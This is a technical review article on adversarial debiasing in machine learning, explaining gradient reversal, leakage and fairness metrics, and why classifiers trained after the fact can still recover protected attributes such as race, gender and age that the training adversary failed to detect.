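# Strengthening the adversary in adversarial debiasing: capacity, loss weight, ensembles and reinitialisation

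## Adversarial debiasing and how its result is measured

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its decisions do not depend on a protected attribute, such as race, gender or age. Two networks train together. One learns the main task, such as telling happy tweets from sad ones. The other, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the first network's internal computations, and training adjusts the first network so that those predictions fail. The method dates from 2015, and researchers still use it in hiring, medicine and disaster relief. Whether the attribute has really been removed must be measured separately, because reducing the adversary to guessing does not prove that it has.

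### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject the alternative of leaving the attribute out of the inputs, which they call "fairness through unawareness". They point out that other features usually predict the attribute, so a model can reconstruct it. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, give ZIP code and surname as stand-ins for race.

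The wording of a tweet can still indicate its author's race, even though tweets have no field for it. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, matched 59.2 million tweets with the racial make-up of the census areas they were sent from, then fitted a statistical model of which words go with which population. The spelling "sholl" (for "sure") was about 1,800 times as probable in the language aligned with African-American areas as in the rest, and "talmbout" ("talking about") about 810 times. Dialect matches race only loosely, because many African-Americans do not write this way and some other people do. Blodgett and colleagues treat the census figures as only a rough proxy for the author's race.

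Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built their experiments on these tweets. A network that they trained to predict race from the text was right 83.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained a network on sentiment alone, in data where race and sentiment had nothing to do with each other, and a fresh classifier could still read race from that network's internal vectors 64.5% of the time. Nothing in the training had rewarded the network for encoding race. (The race labels come partly from the words themselves, so this is an easy case, as Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge.)

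Deleting explicit gender markers from a text removes only some of its information about gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, predicted gender from 24,000 synthetic CVs, using nine off-the-shelf models to turn the biographies into vectors. Accuracy ranged from 96.9% to 99.5% with names, pronouns and titles in place, and from 74.5% to 80.2% with them removed.

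Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs can remove information the model needs to correct for it. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) created a data set whose inputs were the protected attribute and a feature correlated with it. A model given only the correlated feature would still have been biased. Their adversarially debiased model used both inputs and learned a negative weight on the protected attribute, which exactly cancelled the attribute's influence through the correlated feature.

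### The objective and one training step

The model has an encoder, h, which turns an input x into a vector of numbers called the representation. A classifier, c, predicts the main-task label y from the representation, and the adversary, a, predicts the protected attribute z from it. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder is a recurrent network that processes a tweet word by word and outputs a representation of 300 numbers. Their classifier and adversary are small networks with one hidden layer each.

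Write L for the loss, a number that is small when a prediction is confident and right and large when it is confident and wrong. The joint objective, in the form used by Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, is then

min over h and c, max over a:  L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z)

The adversary appears only in the second term. Because of the minus sign, maximising over a minimises the adversary's loss, so the adversary learns to predict z as well as it can. The encoder appears in both terms, and minimising the second makes the adversary's loss large. The adversarial weight λ sets the weight of this goal relative to the main task, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary classifier. The first term is necessary because, as Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, an encoder that maps every input to the same vector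 defeats any adversary but is otherwise useless.

In practice both sides take small steps. Edwards and Storkey alternate, updating the adversary on one batch of examples and the rest of the model on the next. The more common device is gradient reversal, from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, which does everything in one pass. A layer with no weights of its own sits between encoder and adversary. On the way forward it hands the representation on unchanged. On the way back, when the training algorithm works out how each weight affected the loss, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. With learning rate μ, and θ for the weights of each part, one step is:

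- encoder: θ_h ← θ_h − μ (∂L_main/∂θ_h − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_h)
- classifier: θ_c ← θ_c − μ · ∂L_main/∂θ_c
- adversary: θ_a ← θ_a − μ · ∂L_adv/∂θ_a

Suppose the representation of a tweet from group z = 1 is a single number, h = 2. The adversary's probability for that group is σ(w·h), where w = 0.5 and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This gives a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to h is (0.73 − 1) × 0.5, or −0.13, so a larger h would make the group easier to identify. Reversal at λ = 1 turns this into +0.13, which pushes h down. Now suppose a larger h also helps to classify sentiment, with a main-task gradient of −0.20. The sum is −0.07, so h still rises, but more slowly. At λ = 2 the sum is +0.07, so h falls, which hides the group better but reduces sentiment accuracy. In both cases the adversary's weight w grows, so the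 adversary improves in the same step that the reversed gradient updates the encoder.

Papers apply λ in different places, so its values can't always be compared directly. In Ganin and Lempitsky's version, λ scales only the gradient that passes from the adversary to the encoder. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys add λ times the adversary's loss to the main loss, because their reversal layer has already flipped the gradient. Their λ therefore also scales the adversary's own gradient. Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) describe both a layer that multiplies by −λ and a loss that multiplies by λ in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*. If their code does both, their reported λ of 0.2 has an effective value of 0.04 at the encoder.

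### Where the method came from

Ganin and Lempitsky used an adversary for domain adaptation, which means training a model on one kind of data, such as synthetic images, so that it works on another, such as photographs. Their adversary predicted which collection an image came from. Edwards and Storkey applied the technique to fairness by having the adversary predict a protected attribute instead. They named *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer account of the technique, as their inspiration. They tested their method on census records, predicting income with gender as the protected attribute, and on hospital records, predicting readmission with race as the protected attribute.

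Their adversary took the representation as input. Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the model's output instead, so it had to predict the attribute from the decision alone, or from the decision and the true label together. Others have continued to use the representation. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, argue that an adversary is stronger when its input contains more information. *FairITR* (2026), a method for learning which medical treatment to give each patient, also attaches its adversary to a hidden layer.

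### Adversary and attacker

Work on adversarial debiasing uses two easily confused classifiers to predict the protected attribute, the adversary and the attacker. The adversary trains along with the encoder, so the representation it receives changes at every step. After training, the experimenter freezes the encoder, computes the representation of every example, and trains the attacker, a new classifier, to recover the attribute from those vectors. Elazar and Goldberg gave their attacker the same architecture as the adversary and no access to the encoder or the original tweets. It still recovered race from a representation on which the adversary had performed at chance.

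The words "adversary" and "attacker" in these two senses are Elazar and Goldberg's, but usage elsewhere is inconsistent. Han and colleagues call both classifiers "attackers" within a single paragraph, and also call the adversary a "discriminator". Ganin and Lempitsky's "domain classifier" is an adversary, while the "probes" in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) are attackers. The safest way to tell which kind a paper means is to check whether the encoder was still changing while the classifier learned.

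### Leakage

Leakage is how far an attacker's accuracy in predicting the protected attribute exceeds chance. Both groups are equally common in Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, so chance is 50%, and the attacker's 64.5% accuracy on the sentiment network is a leakage of 14.5 points. An accuracy of 40% would also indicate leakage, since reversing the guesses would give 60%. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute guarded when nobody can train a classifier that beats chance. This condition is demanding because it covers every possible attacker, while an experiment tries only a few.

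Some papers report the attacker's raw accuracy as leakage. For a model trained without an adversary, Han and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.6% on the model's representation and 70.1% on its output. Subtracting their ideal value of 50% gives leakages of 35.6 and 20.1 percentage points.

When Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on data in which gender was correlated with sentiment, they trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it couldn't use sentiment to guess gender. If men wrote 80% of the happy tweets and women 80% of the sad ones, for example, an attacker could identify the author's gender 80% of the time from sentiment alone, which the representation is supposed to contain.

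### Fairness of the decisions

Leakage describes a model's representation, while fairness measures describe its decisions. In the invented counts below, a sentiment classifier classifies 100 tweets from each of two groups, half of them happy and half sad, and an attacker guesses each tweet's group from its representation.

| Group | Happy, judged happy | Happy, judged sad | Sad, judged happy | Sad, judged sad | Group guessed correctly |
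|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 64 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 62 |

The attacker is right on 126 tweets out of 200, or 63%, a leakage of 13 points. The attribute is not guarded.

Demographic parity requires that both groups receive the positive decision at the same rate. The classifier labels 50 of the 100 tweets in group A as happy (40 + 10) and 50 of the 100 in group B (30 + 20), so demographic parity holds exactly.

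Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires the decision to be independent of the group among examples with the same true label. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of happy tweets that the classifier classifies as happy, which is 80% in group A (40 of 50) and 60% in group B (30 of 50). The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of sad tweets that it classifies as sad, which is also 80% and 60%. The TPR and TNR gaps are therefore both 20 points. Equalized odds requires both to be zero, so this classifier is far from satisfying it. With more than two labels, there is a gap for each label, and *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) combines the gaps by taking their root mean square.

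Elazar and Goldberg argue in their appendix that, in balanced data, guarding an attribute guarantees both demographic parity and equalized odds. This is true of demographic parity, but the same table gives a counterexample for equalized odds. Suppose the representation held only the classifier's decision. Each group would be classified as "happy" half the time, so no attacker could predict the group better than chance, yet the TPR gap would still be 20 points. As Parikh and colleagues explain, demographic parity follows if the representation is independent of the group, while equalized odds follows if it is independent of the group within each true label.

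The choice between the two criteria matters most when the groups differ in how often the positive label is correct, because demographic parity then rules out even a perfect classifier. According to Parikh and colleagues, the two groups' error rates under demographic parity add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, the error rates sum to at least 30 points, and all of that error may fall on one group. Hardt and colleagues also object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Equalized odds prevents this and always permits the perfect classifier.

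Recent applications mostly report TPR-style gaps, with mixed results. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys compared how many of the best-qualified men and women reached a model's top 100. On the original biographies, adversarial training narrowed the gap for all nine embedding models, and RoBERTa's fell from 54.5 points to 21.2. On the scrubbed biographies the effect varied, and RoBERTa's gap widened from 12.9 to 25.0. In a study of 768 patients, Yata and colleagues found that the TPR gap between age groups grew from 10.0 to 21.5 points on their main test set. Averaged over five other random splits, it shrank from 32.8 to 30.3, with a standard deviation above 27. Only nine diabetics in the main test set were over 50, so a single patient moved that group's rate by 11 points, and neither change is strong evidence. The recruitment result is more reliable, but it covers only the model's decisions.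 Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measured gender leakage before adversarial training and did not train an attacker on the resulting representation.

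## Attackers trained afterwards recover what the training adversary misses

Elazar and Goldberg trained a sentiment classifier with an adversary that tried to predict race. After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. An attacker with the same architecture, trained afterwards on the same tweets, was right 56.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg found such a gap for every task and attribute they tried. Other researchers have since recovered supposedly hidden attributes from census records, gene-expression data and a large language model. It is less clear how far the original result holds beyond its own data.

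### The 2018 experiment

The tweets labelled by race came from DIAL, a corpus by Blodgett and colleagues. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets whose label had an estimated probability above 80%. They drew 166,000 of these for training and 10,000 for development, and measured accuracy on the development set. For gender and age they used PAN16, a dataset from a 2016 author-profiling competition with up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 users. Annotators looked up each user on LinkedIn, judged gender from the name and photograph, and worked out age from a birth date or the start date of a degree. Age has two classes, 18 to 34 and 35 or over. They took 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets from PAN16.

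The main-task labels came from the tweets themselves rather than from annotators. The sentiment label was the happy or sad emoji in the tweet, and the mention-detection label was whether the tweet named another user. The researchers deleted the emoji or username from the text, so the model had to infer the label from the remaining words. They balanced every set on both the main label and the protected attribute.

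The encoder was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The adversary and the attacker each had one hidden layer of 300 units, and the adversarial weight λ was 1. The attacker trained on the encoder's representations of the same tweets used to train the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst case for an attacker, because the encoder had been trained to hide the attribute in those tweets.

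| Main task | Protected attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Main task, no adversary | Main task, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced leakage, but by very different amounts. It removed 59% of the race leakage on the sentiment task (from 14.5 points to 6.0) and 39% on the mention task. It removed 22% of the age leakage and only 16% of the gender leakage. Accuracy on the main task fell by at most 2.7 points.

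Elazar and Goldberg also tabulate the gap between attacker and adversary. For sentiment and race they give 5.0 points, but the accuracies in their text, 49.0% for the adversary and 56.0% for the attacker, are 7.0 points apart. They probably measured both accuracies by their distance from 50%, as they do elsewhere in the paper for accuracies below 50%. The adversary is then one point from chance and the attacker six.

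If that is right, the other gaps they list imply that the adversary finished within half a point of chance for gender and age, but 3.9 points away for race on the mention task. Anyone watching the adversary's accuracy would therefore have had some warning of this race leak, the largest in the table, but almost none of the leaks for gender and age.

Leakage was higher when the training data linked race to sentiment. On a skewed version of the sentiment data, an attacker recovered race 73.5% of the time when the encoder was trained without an adversary and 60.6% when it was trained with one. Leakage of race was higher still in DeepMoji, a publicly available encoder trained without an adversary to predict emojis from 1.2 billion tweets. Attackers recovered race from its representations 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age 67.1%. Elazar and Goldberg got similar accuracy by training a network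 to predict each attribute directly (83.9%, 67.7% and 64.8%).

### Looking for the source of the leak

Overfitting does not explain the leakage. If the encoder had learned to hide race perfectly in its training tweets but not in other tweets, an attacker trained and tested on the training tweets would score 50%. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers scored 62.2% for race on the sentiment task, 64.3% for race on the mention task, 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age. (The caption describes the reported figures as gaps between attacker and adversary, but they fit the accuracies quoted in the text only if they are points above 50%.) In three of the four cases, the training tweets leaked more than the development tweets.

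They also collected another 166,000 tweets for the sentiment and race pair, none of them used in adversarial training. With these tweets, the attacker reached 59.7%, up from 56.0%. They had expected a rise because the encoder had not been trained to hide race in these tweets. It is unclear from the paper whether they retrained the attacker on the new tweets or reused the old one. Retraining seems more likely because the new set is exactly as large as the original training set. It would also help to explain the scores, since an attacker does better when its training and test tweets were both used to train the encoder (62.2%) or both new to it (59.7%) than when it trains on used tweets and is tested on new ones (56.0%).

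To find where in the encoder the information sat, Elazar and Goldberg took two encoders apart. Each consists of an embedding table, which stores a vector for every word, and the LSTM, which combines those vectors into a representation of the whole tweet. One encoder had trained without an adversary. The other was their best protected, trained against five adversaries at once. They exchanged the parts and trained a new attacker on each combination:

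| | Unprotected embeddings | Protected embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected LSTM | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Protected LSTM | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Replacing the unprotected LSTM with the protected one lowered the attacker's accuracy by 5.2 points in the first column and 13.0 in the second. Replacing the embeddings had a smaller effect, and in the top row it increased the leak. The mixed encoders still reached sentiment accuracies of 65.4% and 60.9%, close to those of the originals, so the swap had not simply broken them. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the LSTM is the main source of the leak, though the parts came from separate training runs, so the exact numbers probably don't mean much.

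The embeddings also account for some of the leakage, and they are easier to inspect. The researchers repeated the sentiment and race experiment with ten random starting points and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers identified race correctly for 776 of the 10,000 development tweets. If each attacker had been right 56% of the time and their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been only about 270. So the encoders tended to leak race on the same tweets. Some of the cues are easy to see, such as "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house" in one group and "I want to be tan again" in the other.

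Elazar and Goldberg suspected that the attackers were relying on rare words. The encoder has few chances to adjust the vector of a word that appears only a few times in the training data, so the word could stay strongly associated with one group. They compared the words in tweets that the attackers classified consistently with the words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The words in the consistently classified tweets were rarer, and the difference was highly significant. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since rare words may also be the most distinctive to begin with.

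The same paper tested all four remedies compared in later sections, and none removed the leak completely. It recommended disregarding the adversary's score and checking the representation with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

### Whether the attackers had learned anything general

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* that testing with an attacker trained afterwards can mislead. An attacker uses any correlation it finds between representations and groups. Some correlations, such as that between the phrase "as a mother" and being a woman, hold almost everywhere, but others hold only in one collection of texts or by chance in a finite sample. If an attacker depends on the second kind, its success is weak evidence of how the model will behave on new data.

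This worry arises for PAN16 because it has so few authors. Its 160,000 training tweets come from 436 people, or about 370 each, and a random split puts the same people in both the training and the development set. An attacker could therefore score well by learning individual habits. For example, it could recognise a man who tweets constantly about one football club and predict his gender without learning anything general about how men write. This is much less of a problem for DIAL, which draws on 2.8 million users.

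Barrett and colleagues reran the gender and age experiments on the mention task and held out 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training set. They then tested the same attackers, without retraining them, on text from other sources.

| Test data | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, new authors | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
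| 100 other Twitter users | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another set of tweets, labelled by gender | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Outside PAN16, nearly all the attackers' results are close to chance. The clearest case is age without an adversary, where the attacker found almost 18 points of leakage on PAN16 but practically none on blogs, reviews and other social media. Barrett and colleagues conclude that even the encoder trained without an adversary may never have been biased in a way that would affect new data. They also showed 28 volunteers tweets whose writers' gender the attackers had classified correctly and with high confidence, and the volunteers could not reliably tell which were written by men and which by women.

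In the first row of the table, however, attackers beat chance by 3.7 points for gender and 3.5 for age, even with new authors and an adversary. Barrett and colleagues count both results as significant, so shared authors cannot account for the whole leak and may not account for most of it. On the original development tweets, where authors overlap, the rerun found 3.9 points less leakage for gender than the 2018 paper and 2.6 points less for age. If those differences refer to the encoders trained with an adversary, leakage with shared authors was about 4.6 points for gender and 4.7 for age, only around a point more than without them.

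These small differences are weak evidence, though, because both the training and test sets contain few authors. At 370 tweets per person, 10,000 held-out tweets represent fewer than 30 people. That may be why the age attacker scored 67.9% on new authors without an adversary, while the 2018 attacker scored 59.4% on familiar ones. The 52.6% for the 100 other Twitter users has the same problem. Scoring 2.6 points above chance on 49,600 tweets would be overwhelming evidence of leakage if the tweets were independent, but only 100 people wrote them, and a few who are unusually easy to classify could produce the whole effect. Barrett and colleagues do not count the result as significant.

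The only direct evidence on race is the 59.7% on unseen tweets, because Barrett and colleagues did not test race. If Elazar and Goldberg reused their original attacker, the figure shows that it worked on new tweets, contrary to the objection. If they trained a new one, the figure shows that race was still present in the representations of new tweets, but not that the original attacker could have found it. Either way, the new tweets came from the same corpus and were labelled by the same statistical model, so the figure does not show whether an attacker would work on blogs or hotel reviews.

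The objection also has a logical gap, because an attacker can fail on new text even when the representations of that text still encode the attribute. Suppose that men's tweets score slightly higher than women's on one coordinate of the representation, while for blogs the order is reversed. An attacker trained on tweets would do badly on blogs, although one trained on blogs would do well. Barrett and colleagues trained no attackers on their other collections, so their results don't show whether the information was absent or only encoded differently.

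The right test depends on the concern. Requiring transfer is sensible when the concern is bias in a deployed model, because the model's classifier is fixed and a correlation that changes direction from one sample to the next will not bias it consistently. But someone who holds the representations and some labelled examples can train a new attacker on them, and does not need transfer. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as "orthogonal to the main contribution" of the 2018 paper, which was to show that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

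### Recovery from census and gene-expression data

Two later studies found the same failure in data other than tweets. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) examined two adversarial methods, MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, on UCI Adult, a data set of 1994 US census records. The main task was to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, and the protected attribute was gender. MaxEnt-ARL differs slightly from ordinary gradient reversal because its encoder learns to make the adversary as uncertain as possible instead of wrong. The developers of both methods had reported near-perfect removal of gender on these data because a classifier trained afterwards predicted it poorly.

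Gupta and colleagues trained an attacker with the adversary's own architecture, one hidden layer of 50 units. It could not predict gender at all from the original representations. They then applied standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the same network predicted gender easily when trained again.

Scaling can make group differences easier for a classifier to learn without adding any information. Suppose one coordinate is 5.00 for every woman and 5.01 for every man, with equal numbers of each. A network with ordinary starting weights gives almost the same output for both values. After scaling, the values are −1 and +1, and any classifier can separate them. Without scaling, the network could get the same result by making its first-layer weights about 200 times larger, but training by small steps may take a very long time to reach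 such weights. So an attacker can fail on a representation that separates the groups perfectly, even though its architecture is capable of telling them apart. Standard scaling is a routine step before training a classifier, so a user could expose this weakness by accident.

Scaling the adversary's inputs did little to remove gender from the representation. When Gupta and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs during training, to the adversary's input and hidden layer, an attacker could still recover gender afterwards. Poor scaling therefore explains why the unscaled attacker failed, but not why the encoder could hide gender from the adversary during training. The hidden information also affected decisions, as income classifiers trained on some of these representations had a larger demographic parity gap than a plain network trained without regard to fairness.

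The other study, *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), trained a model to estimate the age of mice from gene expression. Its adversary predicted each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source study, since a model that relies on any of these may fail on data from another laboratory. To keep the adversary strong, the researchers gave it wide shared layers and a separate branch for every attribute, and in each training step they updated it five times and the encoder twice. The adversary's loss rose during training and then levelled off, as one would hope.

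The attacker was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than the adversary that can only use a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates. It still recovered the attributes better than a baseline trained on shuffled labels. Increasing the adversarial weight usually lowered the attacker's accuracy, though not at every step. Paul and colleagues kept the version of each model that predicted age best, without considering leakage, so a version saved at another point in training might have leaked less.

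### A large language model

The encoders in these studies are small and, in the case of tweets, old. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2024. They fine-tuned it to summarise hospital stays from clinical notes and used gradient reversal to hide the patient's recorded race. The five racial groups were equal in size, so chance accuracy is 20%. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data, so an attacker could not succeed by recognising individual people, which was the worry with PAN16's authors.

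A language model produces a vector for every token of its input, and a hospital's software might store any of these vectors or some combination. Liu and colleagues attached their adversary, a single linear layer, to the vector for the last token before the summary begins. They then trained two attackers on the same vector, a logistic regression and a network with a hidden layer. On the model version they selected (λ = 0.02, 1,200 training steps), the attackers scored 20.3% and 20.6%, both indistinguishable from chance on 2,500 test cases. The model's summaries were almost as good as those of a model fine-tuned without an adversary.

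Adversarial training had little to remove in this apparent success. Without it, the same attackers scored only 23.0% and 21.9% after 2,000 steps. When training with λ = 0.02 continued to 2,000 steps, the attackers' accuracy rose to 22.7% and 22.8%, about the same as with no adversary. Liu and colleagues suggest that later training on the summarisation task reorganised the representation and made race readable again. The changes are not much larger than the margin of error (about 1.6 points either way), so the rebound is plausible but not firmly established. Liu and colleagues had chosen the earlier version by a rule fixed in advance, using separate validation data, so it is unlikely that they just picked a lucky result.

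Document search systems often store the average of all the input's token vectors. Attackers on the selected model still recovered race from this average up to 32.6% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, since the adversary had not been trained on that vector. Liu and colleagues therefore trained further models with a two-layer adversary attached to the average itself. Even on the version that leaked least on the validation data, a logistic regression reached 30.8%, more than ten points above chance. They think the average may be harder to clean because it gathers faint cues from across the note. Their fine-tuning also changed only a small set of added weights, which may have left the encoder too little freedom to hide those cues.

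Liu and colleagues saw the same split when they tested for recorded gender. Attackers became less accurate on the last-token vector but could still predict gender well from the average.

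## Why a defeated adversary does not prove removal

When the adversary can do no better than guess, it is natural to conclude that the representation no longer contains the protected attribute. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The adversary's family, meaning every function its architecture can represent, includes all the attackers that anyone might train later.
2. Training keeps the adversary at its best response, the most accurate member of its family for the encoder as it now stands.
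3. The encoder defeats the adversary by removing the information, and not by moving it to a part of the representation that the adversary does not use.
4. Whatever holds for the training data also holds for new data.

Each way of strengthening the adversary can fail. An attribute is gone only if even the best possible attacker cannot recover it, so it helps to work out first what such an attacker could recover.

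### The best possible attacker

Madras and colleagues compare the representations of two groups by means of yes/no tests. A test μ takes a representation r and returns 1 or 0. Its discrepancy is the difference between the groups in how often it returns 1. The statistical distance Δ is the largest discrepancy that any test achieves:

Δ = max over μ of | P(μ(r) = 1 | group 1) − P(μ(r) = 1 | group 0) |

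Δ is 0 if the representations have the same distribution in both groups, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Suppose an encoder has only three possible outputs:

| Representation | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Likelier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| r₂ | 30% | 30% | tie |
| r₃ | 20% | 40% | 1 |

Returning 1 for a representation raises a test's discrepancy if that representation is more common in group 1 and lowers it if it is more common in group 0. The best test therefore returns 1 for r₃ and 0 for r₁, and its answer for r₂ makes no difference. It returns 1 for 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, so Δ = 0.20. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) proves that this rule, picking the more likely group for each representation, is always optimal. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and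 colleagues, 2019) reaches the equivalent result that, for a fixed encoder, the attacker that makes the fewest errors picks the most probable group given the representation.

If the groups are equally large, an attacker's accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the two groups:

accuracy = ½ · P(guess 0 | group 0) + ½ · P(guess 1 | group 1)
= ½ + ½ · [ P(guess 1 | group 1) − P(guess 1 | group 0) ]

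The difference in square brackets is at most Δ, and the likelier-group rule reaches this maximum. The best attacker's accuracy is therefore (1 + Δ)/2. In the example, the best attacker guesses correctly for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, which averages to 60%.

Conversely, if an attacker reaches accuracy p, Δ is at least 2p − 1. The attacker on Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment encoder recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, so Δ is at least 0.12. (This accuracy was measured on 10,000 tweets, which leaves a margin of about one percentage point either way, so a cautious figure would be 0.10.) On the mention task, the minimum is 0.26 for race, 0.17 for gender and 0.15 for age.

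These minimums matter for fairness because an attacker is a downstream classifier. If a company used the sentiment encoder's representations and approved everyone whom the attacker assigned to one group, the two groups' approval rates would differ by 12 points, a demographic parity gap of 0.12. Madras and colleagues prove that no downstream classifier can have a gap larger than Δ, because its decisions are also a yes/no test. They prove a matching result for equalized odds, for which the adversary must also receive the true label. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier may have a gap much smaller than 0.12, but Δ is the largest gap that someone else could produce using the same representation.

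Raw accuracy is a poor guide to Δ when the groups differ in size. Suppose that 74% of people belong to the larger group, and that the representation is a single yes or no, with "yes" for 30% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller. Out of 100 people, about 22 in the larger group and 16 in the smaller get a "yes", so the larger group is the better guess even for a "yes". The most accurate attacker therefore always guesses the larger group and scores 74%, the same as without the representation, although Δ is 0.30. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, avoids this problem, and the bound 2p − 1 still holds for it. Madras and colleagues raise a related objection to cross-entropy, the usual loss for an adversary. On unbalanced data it can steer the adversary away from the largest discrepancy, so they average the adversary's errors within each group instead.

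### Why the adversary's score sets only a minimum

An adversary is one more yes/no test, so its accuracy during training also gives only a minimum for Δ. Three quantities always stand in this order:

discrepancy of the current adversary ≤ discrepancy of the best adversary in its family ≤ Δ

The encoder learns to reduce the discrepancy of the current adversary. Balunović and colleagues point out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on Δ, and this bound can fall to zero while Δ stays at 1. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary scored 49.0% on race, which meant that Δ was at least 0.02, because reversing its guesses would give 51.0%. That bound was correct, but the attacker's accuracy later gave a higher one of 0.12.

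The three quantities coincide if the adversary is at its best response and its family includes the likelier-group rule. Kairouz and colleagues prove that, in this ideal case, with an unrestricted adversary and the usual logarithmic loss, the encoder minimises the mutual information between representation and attribute. Mutual information measures how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the attribute, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The argument from a defeated adversary is therefore sound in theory. But a real adversary is a network of fixed size, part-way through training, and Kairouz and colleagues describe the likelier-group rule as NP-hard to implement.

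As Gupta and colleagues explain, an adversary's loss bounds mutual information only from below. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for remote stroke diagnosis, nevertheless presents an upper bound that depends on its adversary's accuracy. No such bound can hold for an arbitrary adversary. Balunović and colleagues give a counterexample in their tests of MaxEnt-ARL, the method whose encoder learns to make the adversary uncertain. On census data, a classifier from the adversary's own family predicted gender with 50.00% accuracy, which under such a bound would imply no mutual information, but another classifier predicted it from the same representation with 85.18% accuracy. Some methods do minimise an upper bound, such as the one in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), but they do not derive it from an adversary.

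### Attackers outside the adversary's family

A small adversary can miss information that a larger network can easily detect. Suppose each representation consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In group A the two numbers always have the same sign, and in group B they always have opposite signs. Neither number alone helps tell the groups apart. A linear adversary, which can only add up weighted inputs, minimises the usual loss by giving every example a probability of 50%. It could classify three of the four combinations correctly, but the loss from its confident mistake on the fourth would outweigh the gain. A network with one hidden layer can learn to compare the signs and identify the group every time, so Δ is 1.

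Training does not push the encoder to remove such a pattern, because a linear adversary at its best response gives it no gradient. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that downstream users may recover the attribute if their models are more powerful than those used to hide it. Whoever publishes a representation cannot know how powerful the users' models will be.

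Balunović and colleagues measured the effect on the method of Madras and colleagues, again with census data and gender. The adversary had one hidden layer of 8 units, and networks of that size recovered gender with 72.05% accuracy. A network with three layers of 200 units reached 84.58%, which raises the minimum for Δ from 0.44 to 0.69. The small adversary was never defeated, though, and its score was high enough to show that the representation leaked. The experiment therefore shows that a small adversary understates leakage. It would be a stronger finding if the small adversary had been at chance while the larger network scored well above it.

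Giving the adversary more capacity, so that it can represent a wider range of functions, addresses this premise directly. But limited capacity cannot explain every leak. Paul and colleagues name it as one reason why attackers could still recover laboratory details from their gene-expression model, but their attacker was a logistic regression, far simpler than the adversary. They also suggest that some of the attributes may be correlated with the quantity the model predicts, in which case the main task rewards the encoder for keeping information that the adversarial loss penalises.

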